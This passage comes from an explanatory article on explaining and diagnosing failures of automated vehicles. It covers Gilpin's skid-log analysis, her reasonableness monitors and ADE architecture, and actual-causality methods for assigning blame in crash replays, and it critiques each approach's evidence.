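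The network can also reveal a fault. When a value derived from the rules contradicts a measurement, either the model is inadequate or part of the car has failed. If the brake pressure rises and the wheel does not slow, the brake may be broken, or the car may be on a steep descent that the model does not account for. Gilpin's slides include a message that a tyre pressure reading is inconsistent with the state of the car and that the driver should check the right back wheel. But both results printed in the thesis for the mechanical model come from normal braking, so they do not show the model finding a broken part.

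### A skid on an off-ramp

The most ambitious example is an oversteering skid, in which the rear tyres lose their grip on the road and the front tyres keep theirs. It can happen when a driver brakes in a bend at high speed. Gilpin and Yuan built a car in Unity, a game engine, and a motorway interchange based on an off-ramp from Route 95 in Massachusetts. Gilpin reproduced the skid in four runs. The thesis prints this summary of one skid, with times here counted from the first skid warning:

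| Seconds | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| −4.68 | GPS | Heading 321°, 60.3 mph |
| −3.51 | Operator | Brake 0.35, steering 5.0 |
| −3.45 | Driver assistance | Brake 0.4 |
| −2.14 | GPS | Heading 354°, 52.1 mph |
| −0.04 | Operator | Brake 0.90, steering 9.3 |
| 0 | Wheel rate monitor | Skid |
| +0.03 | GPS | Heading 28°, 0.0 mph |
| +0.16 | Operator | Brake 0.91, steering 6.6 |
| +2.92 | GPS | Heading 129°, 0.2 mph |
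| +8.66 | | Stopped |

The operator, here the human driver, brakes moderately, and the driver assistance adds its own braking 0.06 seconds later. More than three seconds after that, the driver is braking far harder and steering further, and the rear of the vehicle slides out.

The recorded speed is zero just after the first skid warning, yet the car then rotates another 100 degrees. Stopping that quickly from 52 mph would have required an average deceleration above 10 m/s², more than most road tyres can deliver. Perhaps the simulator recorded only forward speed, which can be close to zero while a car slides sideways. An investigator who took the figure literally would conclude that the car had already stopped as the skid began.

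The program uses its physics model to explain the skid. A tyre's maximum grip is roughly μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and N is the normal force between them. Braking with deceleration a shifts a load of mah/L from the rear tyres to the front, where m is the car's mass, h is the height of its centre of mass and L is the distance between its axles. In a 1,500 kg car with h at 0.55 metres and L at 2.7 metres, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 2,100 newtons off the rear tyres, which could be more than a third of what they usually carry. Turning similarly shifts load from the tyres on the inside of the bend to those on the outside.

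The model takes the forward and sideways acceleration from the log and infers how the force on each wheel changed. Gilpin calls it semi-quantitative because it calculates with numbers but reports the results in words. For the skid, it reports that the force on the right front tyre increased and the forces on the other three decreased. That pattern fits a car braking in a left-hand bend, and it also shows why the project needed numbers:

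| Tyre | Effect of braking | Effect of turning left | Sum without numbers | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left front | Increasing | Decreasing | Unknown | Decreased |
| Right front | Increasing | Increasing | Increasing | Increased |
| Left rear | Decreasing | Decreasing | Decreasing | Decreased |
| Right rear | Decreasing | Increasing | Unknown | Decreased |

Without magnitudes, the program could not determine whether the right rear tyre had lost load, so it could not conclude that both rear tyres had. Sussman and Kagal report that the project built a purely qualitative physical model. People found it easy to understand, but it lacked the detail to explain skids.

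According to the printed explanation, the force at the rear wheels "exceeds the traction threshold". Since they lost traction, "the friction of the contact patches MUST HAVE decreased" (the contact patches are the areas where the tyres touch the road). The program then infers that the normal forces must have decreased too, and reports that this is consistent with the accelerometers. In a second example, an ordinary left turn, the forces stay within the threshold and the program reports that the car is turning safely.

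"Must have" is too strong, because the rear tyres would also lose grip on ice, or if the brakes locked them, even with no change in the normal force. The program has reasoned from effect to cause, which supports only a likely conclusion, and treated the result as certain. Assuming that a slowing wheel proves someone braked is the same mistake. The accelerometers don't seem to provide an independent check either, because the model calculated the forces from their readings.

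It is also doubtful that the explanation describes the skid in the log. If the log's headings are compass bearings, the car was turning right, which would have shifted load onto its left tyres, but the tyre forces in the explanation fit a left turn. The thesis does not link the explanation to the log, so they may come from different runs.

### Who caused the skid?

The log establishes the order of events, which would help settle an argument between a driver and a manufacturer. The driver braked before the driver assistance did, and also made the last recorded input before the skid, braking hard and steering further into the turn. That second input is the most obvious possible cause, although 0.04 seconds is very little time for a real car's brakes to build up pressure and upset its balance. The driver may have begun pressing the brake harder before the log recorded it, or the earlier braking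 may have contributed.

The machine's share of the braking is harder to determine, because the log does not show how the car combined the driver's 0.35 with the assistance's 0.4. If the car added them, the machine supplied slightly more than half of the early braking. If it used the larger value, it would have braked at 0.4 even without the driver's foot on the pedal. No entry shows the assistance releasing the brakes, so it may still have been acting when the rear slid out. The log also does not record why the assistance braked.

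The program's explanation of the skid mentions neither the driver nor the driver assistance, and it would be the same whichever of them had braked. The mechanical model has a single box for the operator, which Gilpin said could be a human or an autonomous system. Anyone trying to divide responsibility would therefore have to rely on labels in the log, but the simulated CAN format, as printed in the thesis, has one code for the brakes and none for driver assistance.

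A court would probably also ask whether the car would have skidded without the driver assistance. One way to find out is to repeat the drive with that braking removed. This was possible in the simulator, but the four runs reproduced the same event, so the question remains unanswered.

People often want a more ordinary kind of explanation. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' advice page for drivers, *2.19 Skid Control and Recovery*, lists four causes of skids: braking too hard, steering too sharply, accelerating too hard and driving too fast. It attributes most serious skids to driving too fast for the conditions. A driver could avoid each of these causes next time. The program's account of the normal forces is closer to the physics, but a driver could learn little from it without knowing what had changed those forces.

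### How far the method reaches

The evidence for the method is a few worked examples, which Gilpin chose because they were interesting. The thesis does not report how often its explanations of logs were right. Gilpin could have measured this in a simulator, where whoever sets up a run knows whether the road was icy or the brakes were faulty and can check the program's answer against that.

Real logs would be harder to use. Manufacturers keep the meanings of their CAN codes secret, and the codes differ between makes and models. Gilpin described decoding them as a huge effort and said that the program for the simulated Prius would not work on any other vehicle. *LibreCAN*, by Pesé, Stacer and colleagues, presents a tool that translates CAN messages automatically. Gilpin and her colleagues also had no access to logs from real accidents, though they could record data from their own cars through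 a plug.

A program for a new vehicle would need its own data format, rules for detecting events and a model of every relevant part, but the commands that trace and print the reasons could stay the same. Gilpin's mechanical and physics models ran separately, which she names as a limitation. If a car slows on a hill while its driver brakes, only a combined model could work out how much the hill and the braking each contributed. The explanations were also static, and Gilpin expected the program to need optimising before it could run in a moving car.

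The approach suits problems that engineers can write as a formula. Gilpin's code for parallel parking calculates the shortest gap a car can fit into as

m = d − l − k + √(r² − l² + (l + k)² − (√(r² − l²) − w)²)

where d is the car's length, l the distance between its axles, k the distance from its front wheels to its nose, r its turning radius and w the width of the car parked in front. With the figures in the code, the answer is about 8.8 metres for a car 4.8 metres long. If the car refused a gap of 7 metres, the explanation would be short and easy to check.

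The code may also have the wrong turning radius. It gives 10.82 metres, which would be normal for the diameter of a family car's turning circle but is very large for the radius. If the true radius is half that, the car needed a gap of only about 6.6 metres and should have parked. The explanation would still be faithful to the car's calculation, and because it lists the figures that led to the refusal, an engineer could find the suspicious one in minutes.

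Gilpin pointed out in 2018 that automated vehicles have the same mechanics and physics as other cars, so the same models should still apply, with perception and more sensors added. The models do apply to everything that happens after a command. For the car that braked for steam, the program could show that the wheels slowed because the brakes tightened, and that the brakes tightened because the operator's command increased. But the operator in that car is the planner, and the model contains no rules for how a planner chooses or how a perception system labels what its sensors detect. Nobody can write such rules when those parts are trained networks. For them, Gilpin used reasonableness monitors, which test a part's output against rules and commonsense facts without modeling how the part produced it.

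## What happens when the vehicle's own parts disagree?

Gilpin's reasonableness monitors can check both trained networks and parts whose supplier keeps the code secret. A monitor takes a part's output, such as the scene description "a mailbox crosses the street", labels it reasonable or unreasonable, and gives reasons for the label. Those reasons don't explain why the part produced that output.

### How a monitor rejects a walking mailbox

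The monitor first tags each word by its part of speech and splits the sentence into a subject, a verb and an object. It then classifies the action the verb describes, using a scheme Gilpin borrowed from the computer scientist Roger Schank, who reduced the verbs of ordinary language to a small set of basic acts. The monitor uses five of them: taking something in, expelling something, grasping, moving, and pushing or hitting.

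To match "crosses" to one of these acts, the monitor searches ConceptNet, a free database that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is a". Gilpin chose a few anchor words for each act, such as "eat" and "drink" for taking something in and "move" and "go" for moving. The monitor follows the "is a" links from the verb and picks the act whose anchor word is the fewest links away. For "cross", that act is moving. Another search classifies the subject, the mailbox, as an object.

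Gilpin limited what each class can do as the subject of a sentence:

| Class | Acts it can perform |
|---|---|
| Person, animal or vehicle | All five |
| Object | Grasping |
| Weather | Pushing or hitting |
| Plant or place | None |

The monitor treats vehicles as able to move because Gilpin assumed that people control them. It rejects the sentence about the mailbox because it treats objects as unable to move. For a similar sentence about a laptop, it outputs the reason that a laptop is an object and cannot move on its own.

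Context can change whether the monitor accepts a sentence. If the mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane, the monitor treats the event as pushing instead of moving, and it accepts the sentence because weather can push a mailbox. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand, as ConceptNet did not supply this exception.

A second version of the monitor also checks driving plans. Gilpin drew its rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual, using a script to find sentences containing words such as "if" and "because". The script produced 221 candidate rules, and she kept 90. Using such rules, the monitor can approve a plan to wait at a green light because a pedestrian is in the road.

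### 100 sentences and 100 raters

Gilpin tested the monitor on 100 scene descriptions she wrote, half sensible and half absurd. It misclassified 18, rejecting ten sensible descriptions and accepting eight absurd ones. She traced 14 of the mistakes to ConceptNet and four to the program that splits up the sentences.

In one failure, the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street. ConceptNet listed a hamburger as food and food as an animal, and animals can cross streets. The conclusion follows from the premises, but one is false. The monitor's output included the claim that a hamburger is an animal, so a reader can immediately see where it went wrong.

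The monitor made no mistakes on driving plans, but this test was much easier. Gilpin combined four traffic light states, three manoeuvres and the presence or absence of a pedestrian to make 24 cases. That is few enough for a handful of rules to cover them all in advance.

She then recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations. Half concerned driving plans and half scene descriptions, each split evenly between reasonable and unreasonable verdicts. The average rating was 3.94 on a scale from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing), and every explanation averaged above 3.5. People rated explanations of reasonable verdicts slightly higher than those of unreasonable ones, and scene descriptions slightly higher than driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

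These ratings measure how plausible the explanations are. The study had no comparison group that saw a bare verdict or a deliberately wrong explanation, so it is hard to know how much the stated reasons contributed to the scores.

A greater weakness is that a sensible description can still be false. Gilpin acknowledges this problem with programs that write captions for photographs, whose mistakes usually describe an ordinary scene that isn't the one in the picture. The monitor would also have accepted the false pedestrian in the steam example, since people sometimes stand in roads.

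Later researchers have tried using a language model for the commonsense check instead of a database and hand-written constraints. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) instructs one to act as a car's fault monitor and assess whether the car can drive safely in the presence of each object. In one example, the model flags a green balloon because the car might mistake it for a green traffic light. Gilpin's monitor has no rule that would flag a balloon. But a language model is itself a trained network, so the reasons it gives need checking in a way that a link in ConceptNet does not.

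### Three monitors and a synthesizer

A description can be sensible but false, and other parts of the car may have evidence against it. Gilpin's architecture, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), therefore puts monitors around several parts and adds a component to weigh their reports. Gilpin defines an anomaly as something that the neighbouring parts together cannot explain, whereas most anomaly detection looks for statistical outliers.

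Gilpin modelled the design on human committees, whose members can observe and correct each other's work. Her simplified car has three groups of parts: vision, LiDAR, and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power. The parts produce very different data, so ADE first translates everything into short statements of the same form, such as "object 4 has the size 'large'". Vision already produces labels in words. A separate program turns the LiDAR's distance measurements into descriptions of objects and their movement, and the log analysis she developed for skids describes what the brakes, steering and power are doing.

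Each monitor judges its own group's statements and passes on the verdict and reasons. If the groups agree, the explanation synthesizer summarises them. If they conflict, it decides which group to trust by checking their statements against a ranked list of priorities:

1. Passenger safety
2. Passengers' perception of their safety
3. Passenger comfort
4. Efficiency, such as a short route

Gilpin implemented only passenger safety. The list omits people outside the car, so the synthesizer protects a pedestrian only when it classifies the pedestrian as a threat to the passengers.

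### The rule for passenger safety

Gilpin wrote the safety rule in formal logic. Slightly simplified, it defines a threat as

threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, s) ∧ large(x, s)

where x is an object, s is a moment in time and ∧ means "and". An object is a threat exactly when it is moving, close to the car and large. The rule for passengers covers two successive moments, s and t:

velocity(s) = velocity(t) ∧ no x such that threat(x, s) or threat(x, t) ⇒ passenger safe

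Velocity here is described in words, such as "fast, forward", not as an exact speed. The passenger is safe if the description stays the same from one moment to the next and there is no threat at either moment.

From this rule the synthesizer builds an argument tree, which lists everything it must check to establish that the passenger is safe:

- The car's velocity is the same at s and t.
- For every object, at least one of these is true at s, and at least one is true at t:
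  - The object is not moving.
  - The object is not near the car.
  - The object is not large.

The rule is easy to inspect, and doing so reveals several problems. Under this rule, a stationary object is never a threat, however close, so the stopped vehicles that Ford's Mustangs hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia would not have counted as threats. A bus in the next lane counts as a threat even if it is pulling away. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child changes its velocity, so the rule cannot establish that its passengers are safe while the car is braking.

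The rule might also have supported the needless stop for steam. LiDAR can register a plume, and if the program described the plume as a large moving object near the car, it would meet the definition of a threat. Gilpin suggests that data from weather sensors could reduce the weight given to the LiDAR monitor's claims in rain, fog or snow, when LiDAR is unreliable. Handling steam from a vent in the road would require a separate sensor or rule.

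### The Tempe crash in a simulator

Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the resulting log. The monitors reported as follows:

| Monitor | What it checked | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | One object labelled as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object | Unreasonable: the labels have nothing in common except that such things can be in the same place | Discount |
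| LiDAR | A large object, moving | Reasonable: a car should avoid such an object | Avoid |
| Tactics | Ten seconds of fast, straight driving | Reasonable: the car's motion is steady | Proceed |

The LiDAR and tactics monitors both classified their inputs as reasonable, but their recommendations conflicted. The synthesizer checked the object against the safety rule, concluded that it was a threat and added this to its list of facts, which gave it a strong reason to trust LiDAR. It discounted the vision system's changing labels but kept the detection, since something was clearly there.

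The final output begins, "The best option is to veer and slow down." It then gives three reasons: the car is travelling too fast to stop suddenly, the vision system is inconsistent, and the LiDAR data strongly support avoiding the object crossing the street.

Keeping the object while doubting its label was sound advice, and Uber's later software did much the same with tracking histories.

The simulation is a weak test of ADE, however, because Gilpin supplied much of the evidence by hand. She entered the changing labels herself to match the crash, rather than getting them from a vision system, which left little for the vision monitor to detect. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so she also added noise to the LiDAR data to make the detected object as long as a pedestrian with a bicycle. Size is one of the three conditions for a threat, so this change bears directly on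 the conclusion.

The simulated conflict between vision and LiDAR also differs from what the NTSB eventually found. Gilpin quotes the agency's rougher preliminary report. In the real SUV, the first two labels came from radar and LiDAR, so vision was not the only source of confusion. The larger problem was the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history. The simulated car has no equivalent rule, so ADE could not have identified it.

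ADE's output also doesn't explain what Uber's software did. It recommends an action and gives reasons for it. An investigator would want to know why the SUV kept going, which even a faithful account of ADE's reasoning wouldn't explain.

The recommendation itself is doubtful. Gilpin's rules for tactics treat sudden stops at high speed as unsafe, however far away the danger is. By a rough calculation, an SUV travelling at 44 mph and braking within Uber's limits would stop in about 40 metres, a distance it would cover in two seconds at that speed. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. If ADE had recognised the threat within three seconds of that, the car could have stopped in time.

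### Challenging the argument in a hearing

Gilpin hopes that people will eventually be able to challenge a machine's explanation in an adversarial proceeding, such as a trial, where each side tests the other's evidence. The argument tree would help because it links each conclusion to its reasons. A lawyer could add or remove a fact and run the synthesizer through the tree again. The result would be a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if that fact had been different.

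In the simulated Tempe case, if a lawyer removed the statement that the LiDAR object was moving, the object would no longer meet the definition of a threat, and the synthesizer would lose its main reason for recommending that the car veer. An opposing lawyer could add that it was raining, which would weaken the LiDAR evidence. A system that gives only a conclusion is much harder to question this way.

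However, the answers would only describe how the synthesizer's conclusion would have changed. They could not establish whether Uber's software would have braked, because the tree does not contain that software. They also could not show whether Herzberg would have lived, which depends on speeds and distances as well. The tree treats the monitors' statements as true, so a false one, such as the Cruise taxi's report of a side impact, would go uncorrected until someone challenged it.

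### Errors inserted into nuScenes

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore in which people have labelled the objects and marked their size. The published labels are carefully checked, so she had to introduce mistakes. In each frame, a single moment of a recording, her program altered about half the objects at random, either replacing an object's label with another or changing its recorded size by up to two standard deviations.

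She compared three versions of ADE on the 18,538 labelled objects in a smaller sample of the data. One had no synthesizer and reported every error that any monitor found. Another always preferred one arbitrarily chosen part of the car. The third used the safety priority. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Version | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
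| One part always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

A false positive is an alarm about a correct object, and a false negative is an altered object that the program accepted. Always preferring one part cut false negatives by more than half but slightly increased false positives. The safety priority reduced both.

Each row adds up to 100 per cent, so the error rates are shares of all the objects. About half the objects were labelled correctly, so the version with the safety priority falsely flagged nearly one in ten of those. In ordinary driving, wrong labels should be much rarer than in this test. If one label in a hundred were wrong and the program performed equally well, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real error it caught. An engineer would probably want a much lower false alarm rate before connecting ADE to the brakes.

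It is not obvious why the safety priority helped so much. Gilpin says that it made the program more likely to classify threatening objects as erroneous, but the alterations were random, so threatening objects should have been no more likely than others to be wrong. Some of the improvement may come from how she made the errors. By her description, she added between zero and two standard deviations to an object's size, which can only make it larger, and large objects are more likely to count as threats.

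In one printed example, the program changed a pedestrian's label to "traffic cone", and ADE rejected the new label because the object was too tall for a cone. This reason is correct and easy to check. But the output ends with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", and the pedestrian was on the right, so a car that followed this output could disregard a person because its software had mislabelled her. Gilpin's own principle is to doubt the label and keep the detection, as ADE did in the simulated Tempe case.

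When researchers insert the errors themselves, they know which objects are wrong and can count how many the program finds. Gilpin's test shows that ADE can often detect a mismatch between an object's label and its size, and that a rule for settling conflicts improves the result. But the scores depend heavily on the errors she chose. She notes that with much larger size changes, the false positives and negatives would approach zero because the mistakes would be obvious. With very small changes, an altered object may be almost impossible to tell from a correct one.

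The test covers only objects that people had already found and marked, so it contains no pedestrians whom every sensor missed and no steam that software mistook for a person. Real failures can also mislead several sensors at once, which leaves no disagreement for ADE to detect. Gilpin altered single frames instead of whole sequences because longer errors would have required careful tracking of objects. The most important error in the Tempe crash developed over several seconds, so the test could not have included a similar error.

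Gilpin had hoped to use real mistakes from the best programs in the nuScenes competitions, but most were not open source, and she found no trained model she could use. Other researchers have since looked for errors that nobody inserted. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance* (2021) reports finding more than 150 of them in two widely used methods for combining sensor data. Running ADE on such a collection would be a much better test of whether it can settle real disagreements.

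*Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) presented ADE and left other ways of testing it on errors to future work. A systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), pointed out that the researchers had not run a user study of ADE's explanations. The 100 people on Mechanical Turk had rated the output of single monitors, so it was still unknown how useful the synthesizer's conclusions were in practice.

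### Correcting the rules and the explanations

A monitor with fixed rules will keep flagging anything its designers did not foresee. In her thesis, Gilpin tested a monitor that could add rules from experience, using a small robot car and coloured cones for traffic lights. The car drove through 15 sequences of cones, three times each. The monitor treated an unexpected event that happened once as an exception, but could turn a recurring one into a rule. In one log, a red cone twice followed a green one with no yellow between them, and the monitor wrote a rule that accepted red after green.

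That would be useful in a city where the lights have no yellow phase, but it could also teach a car that common bad driving is acceptable. To prevent this, the program scored the emotional tone of each explanation and learned only from neutral or positive ones. But "I saw a car run a red light" was scored as neutral, so the filter would not have stopped the program from learning a rule from it. Gilpin recognised a similar problem with emergency vehicles, which often drive through red lights, and concluded that a person would have to check what the program learned.

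In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) turned from correcting rules to correcting explanations. When a person gives a wrong explanation, others can dispute it and the person can retract it, but machine explanations usually don't allow this. She proposed adding layers of information to an explanation, such as people's annotations or the system's confidence in it. The paper is short and contains no new experiment. Gilpin also asked whether a self-explaining system could anticipate failures instead of justifying them afterwards. In a talk, *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Driving*, she likewise proposed using explanations to test vehicles before they go on the road.

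Researchers now also build monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare the stated reasoning with the path the model plans. When given only the path's coordinates, the monitors often mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre and falsely reported a contradiction. Describing the path relative to the lane raised the score of the strongest language model in the test from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 means finding every contradiction with no false alarms.

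## Can the cause of a failure be found by replaying it?

Gilpin's argument tree can show how the synthesizer's conclusion would change if a lawyer removed a fact, but not what the car would have done. To find that out, an analyst has to run the driving software again. The analyst rebuilds the road in a simulator, places the car and everything around it in their logged positions, and lets the software drive. If the crash happens again, the analyst changes one thing, such as the position of a parked van, and repeats the run. If the car now gets through safely, the crash depended on the van's position.

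Software engineers have long debugged ordinary programs in a similar way. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe delta debugging, which repeats a failed test with parts of the input removed until only the parts needed for the failure remain. Driving software is harder to debug because its outputs affect what the sensors detect next. Each module may run thousands of times in one test, so a small early difference can lead to a very different drive.

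The analyst also has to decide what the other road users will do. In the crash replays of *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a predetermined path while the automated one drives freely. This keeps the rest of the event constant, but a vehicle on a fixed path cannot react. If the automated car brakes a second earlier in the replay, the vehicle behind may run into it where a real driver would have stopped. Simulated drivers who react avoid this problem, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts how people drive.

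Replaying the case of the car that braked for steam would require the simulator to produce a plume that the perception system again mistakes for a pedestrian. If the replay does not reproduce the original event before anything is changed, altering the replay can't reveal much about the event's cause.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

The simplest kind of replay removes one factor at a time. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) uses this method to measure which objects influence PlanT 2.0, an open-source planner built on a neural network. It removes each object in turn from a scene in CARLA, reruns the drive and records how much the driving changes. But if two parked vans each leave too little room to pass, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

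Courts use the same reasoning in the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. It fails in the same way, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. An automated car comes upon a stopped van and will hit it if braking starts more than 0.9 seconds late. Perception labels the van 1.2 seconds late, a pause to guard against false alarms adds 1.0 second, and slow brakes add 0.2. Let L, P and B equal 1 if the late label, the pause and the slow brakes are present, and 0 if they are not. The total delay D and the crash C are then

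D = 1.2L + 1.0P + 0.2B

C = 1 if D > 0.9, and otherwise C = 0

With all three faults present, the delay is 2.4 seconds and the car crashes. Removing only the late label would cut the delay to 1.2 seconds, removing only the pause to 1.4, and removing only the slow brakes to 2.2. The car would still crash in each case, so by the but-for test none of the three faults caused the crash. If a different company were responsible for each fault, each could truthfully argue that the crash would have happened even without its own.

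### A definition of actual cause

An actual cause is a factor that brought about one particular event, rather than a factor that tends to bring about such events. In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that handles redundant causes by letting the analyst change other factors before applying the but-for test.

The definition needs a model M, which consists of variables and equations such as those above, and a context u, the outside facts that determine what actually happened. The notation [P ← 0] means that the analyst sets P to 0, whatever value it really had. As Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restates the 2001 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

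- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** The variables can be divided into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ and w such that
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.
- **AC3.** X contains nothing superfluous.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, and ¬ means "not". Condition (a) requires that changing X prevents the outcome once the analyst has set W to w. Condition (b) requires that the outcome still happens if X keeps its actual value, even when the analyst holds any of the variables in Z at their actual values.

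To test the late label, the analyst first removes the pause. The delay is then 1.4 seconds with the late label and 0.2 without it, so the car crashes only when the label is late, which makes the late label an actual cause. The pause is an actual cause for the same reason. The slow brakes are not, because the car crashes with or without them if either of the other delays is present, and 0.2 seconds is too little to cause a crash if both are absent.

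Condition (b) deals with cases where one potential cause produces the outcome before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. If the analyst adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle, condition (b) rules out Billy's throw, because his rock never hit it.

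The answer therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. Two experts could apply the same definition to the same crash log and reach different conclusions because one left out a variable. Halpern's 2015 version reduces one source of disagreement by letting the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, the late label and the pause together are the cause of the crash. Halpern knew of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and thought the best one could do was show that it was useful.

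### Degrees of responsibility

The definition gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), added a scale. A factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A factor that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each scores 1/6.

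In the illustration, the late label and the pause each become decisive after one other change, so both score 1/2. The result can be very sensitive to the reconstruction, however. Suppose the car could have started braking 1.1 seconds late, instead of 0.9, and still have stopped in time:

| Factor | Delay | Responsibility with 0.9 s to spare | Responsibility with 1.1 s to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
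| Late label | 1.2 s | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pause | 1.0 s | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Slow brakes | 0.2 s | 0 | 1/2 |

With 1.1 seconds to spare, the pause alone would not cause a crash, but the pause and the slow brakes together would. So a 0.2-second error in the replay would determine whether the brake supplier is cleared or scores as high as everyone else.

The second set of scores has another weakness. Two pairs of repairs would now prevent the crash: the label and the pause, or the label and the brakes. The label belongs to both pairs, yet it scores no higher than the pause or the brakes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes the measure for this and proposes using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that takes every such group into account. Here it gives the label 2/3 and the pause and the brakes 1/6 each.

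### Which obstacles made the car crash?

Two 2026 papers, both co-written by Chockler, apply these ideas to a simulated car steered by a neural network. In Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, the car must reach the end of a track without hitting any round obstacles. When it crashes, the program looks for a *sufficient explanation*, a smallest set of obstacles that makes the car crash in the same way when all the others are removed.

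Earlier programs of this kind explained why an image classifier chose a label, for example by finding a few pixels that were enough to produce it. Elimelech and colleagues had to adapt this approach for a car. They keep the shape of the track fixed, because an obstacle's position makes sense only in relation to it. They exclude any obstacle that the car's LiDAR had not detected before the crash, since it can't have influenced the steering.

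The third change is that Elimelech and colleagues treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. If the analyst removes an obstacle and the car hits a different one further on, it has still crashed, but the remaining obstacles don't explain the original crash. Requiring the car to follow exactly the same path would be too strict, because almost any change to the scene alters the path slightly.

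The first algorithm reruns the drive with every possible subset of the detected obstacles on the track and keeps the smallest subset that reproduces the crash. This always finds the best answer, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of runs, so thirty obstacles would need more than a billion.

The second algorithm uses approximate degrees of responsibility to search in a better order:

1. Remove random groups of detected obstacles, for example 200 times, and rerun the drive each time.
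2. Keep the groups whose removal prevented the original crash, and discard any group that contains a smaller one.
3. Give each obstacle a score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to.
4. Starting with the highest score, put obstacles on an empty track one at a time until the original crash happens again.
5. Try every subset of those obstacles and keep the smallest one that still reproduces the crash.

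Elimelech and colleagues tested both on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, an open-source simulator, with eight crashes for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of runs, including those used for the random removals:

| Obstacles on track | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 random removals | Guided, 200 | Guided, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
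| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, with a median of two or three obstacles. On simple tracks it usually needed more runs, because the random removals alone took more runs than the entire exhaustive search. With 12 or 15 obstacles and 200 random removals, it saved about two-thirds of the runs. With 15 obstacles and only 100 removals, it was slower than the exhaustive search, probably because the rougher scores left more obstacles to sort through in step 5.

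The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* reported that the team's algorithm needs "orders of magnitude" less computation. The paper's closest result to that comes from skipping step 5. With 15 obstacles, this cut the median number of runs from 1,152 to 109, about a tenth, but the explanations then contained a median of 9.5 obstacles instead of three, which made them far less useful for finding the cause.

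These crashes also avoid the problem of fidelity, because they first happened in the simulator and the program could repeat them exactly. The car was the only thing on the track that moved. Even with a perfect explanation of this kind, an engineer would learn only which arrangement of obstacles makes the network fail, not what in the network produced the bad steering.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

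A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash so that they can study it and test a repair. It doesn't show how to prevent the crash, because another set of obstacles may also be enough to cause it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the *necessary explanation*, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents the original crash.

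In their example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does, even though those two alone would not have caused it. Obstacles 1 and 3 are redundant in the same way as the late label and the pause.

Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the car from hitting it, but that explanation is too obvious to be useful. In their experiments, Yaacov and colleagues do not remove the obstacle that the car hit, so the program has to search for other causes.

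The algorithm resembles the earlier guided search but starts from the full scene instead of an empty track. It makes 50 random removals, scores the obstacles as before, and removes them in order of score until the original crash no longer happens. It then tries every subset of the removed obstacles to find the smallest one whose removal prevents the crash. If a track is safe when empty, the algorithm always finds an answer, because in the worst case it removes every obstacle it is allowed to. In the experiments, the obstacle the car hit has to stay, so the guarantee seems to need one more assumption.

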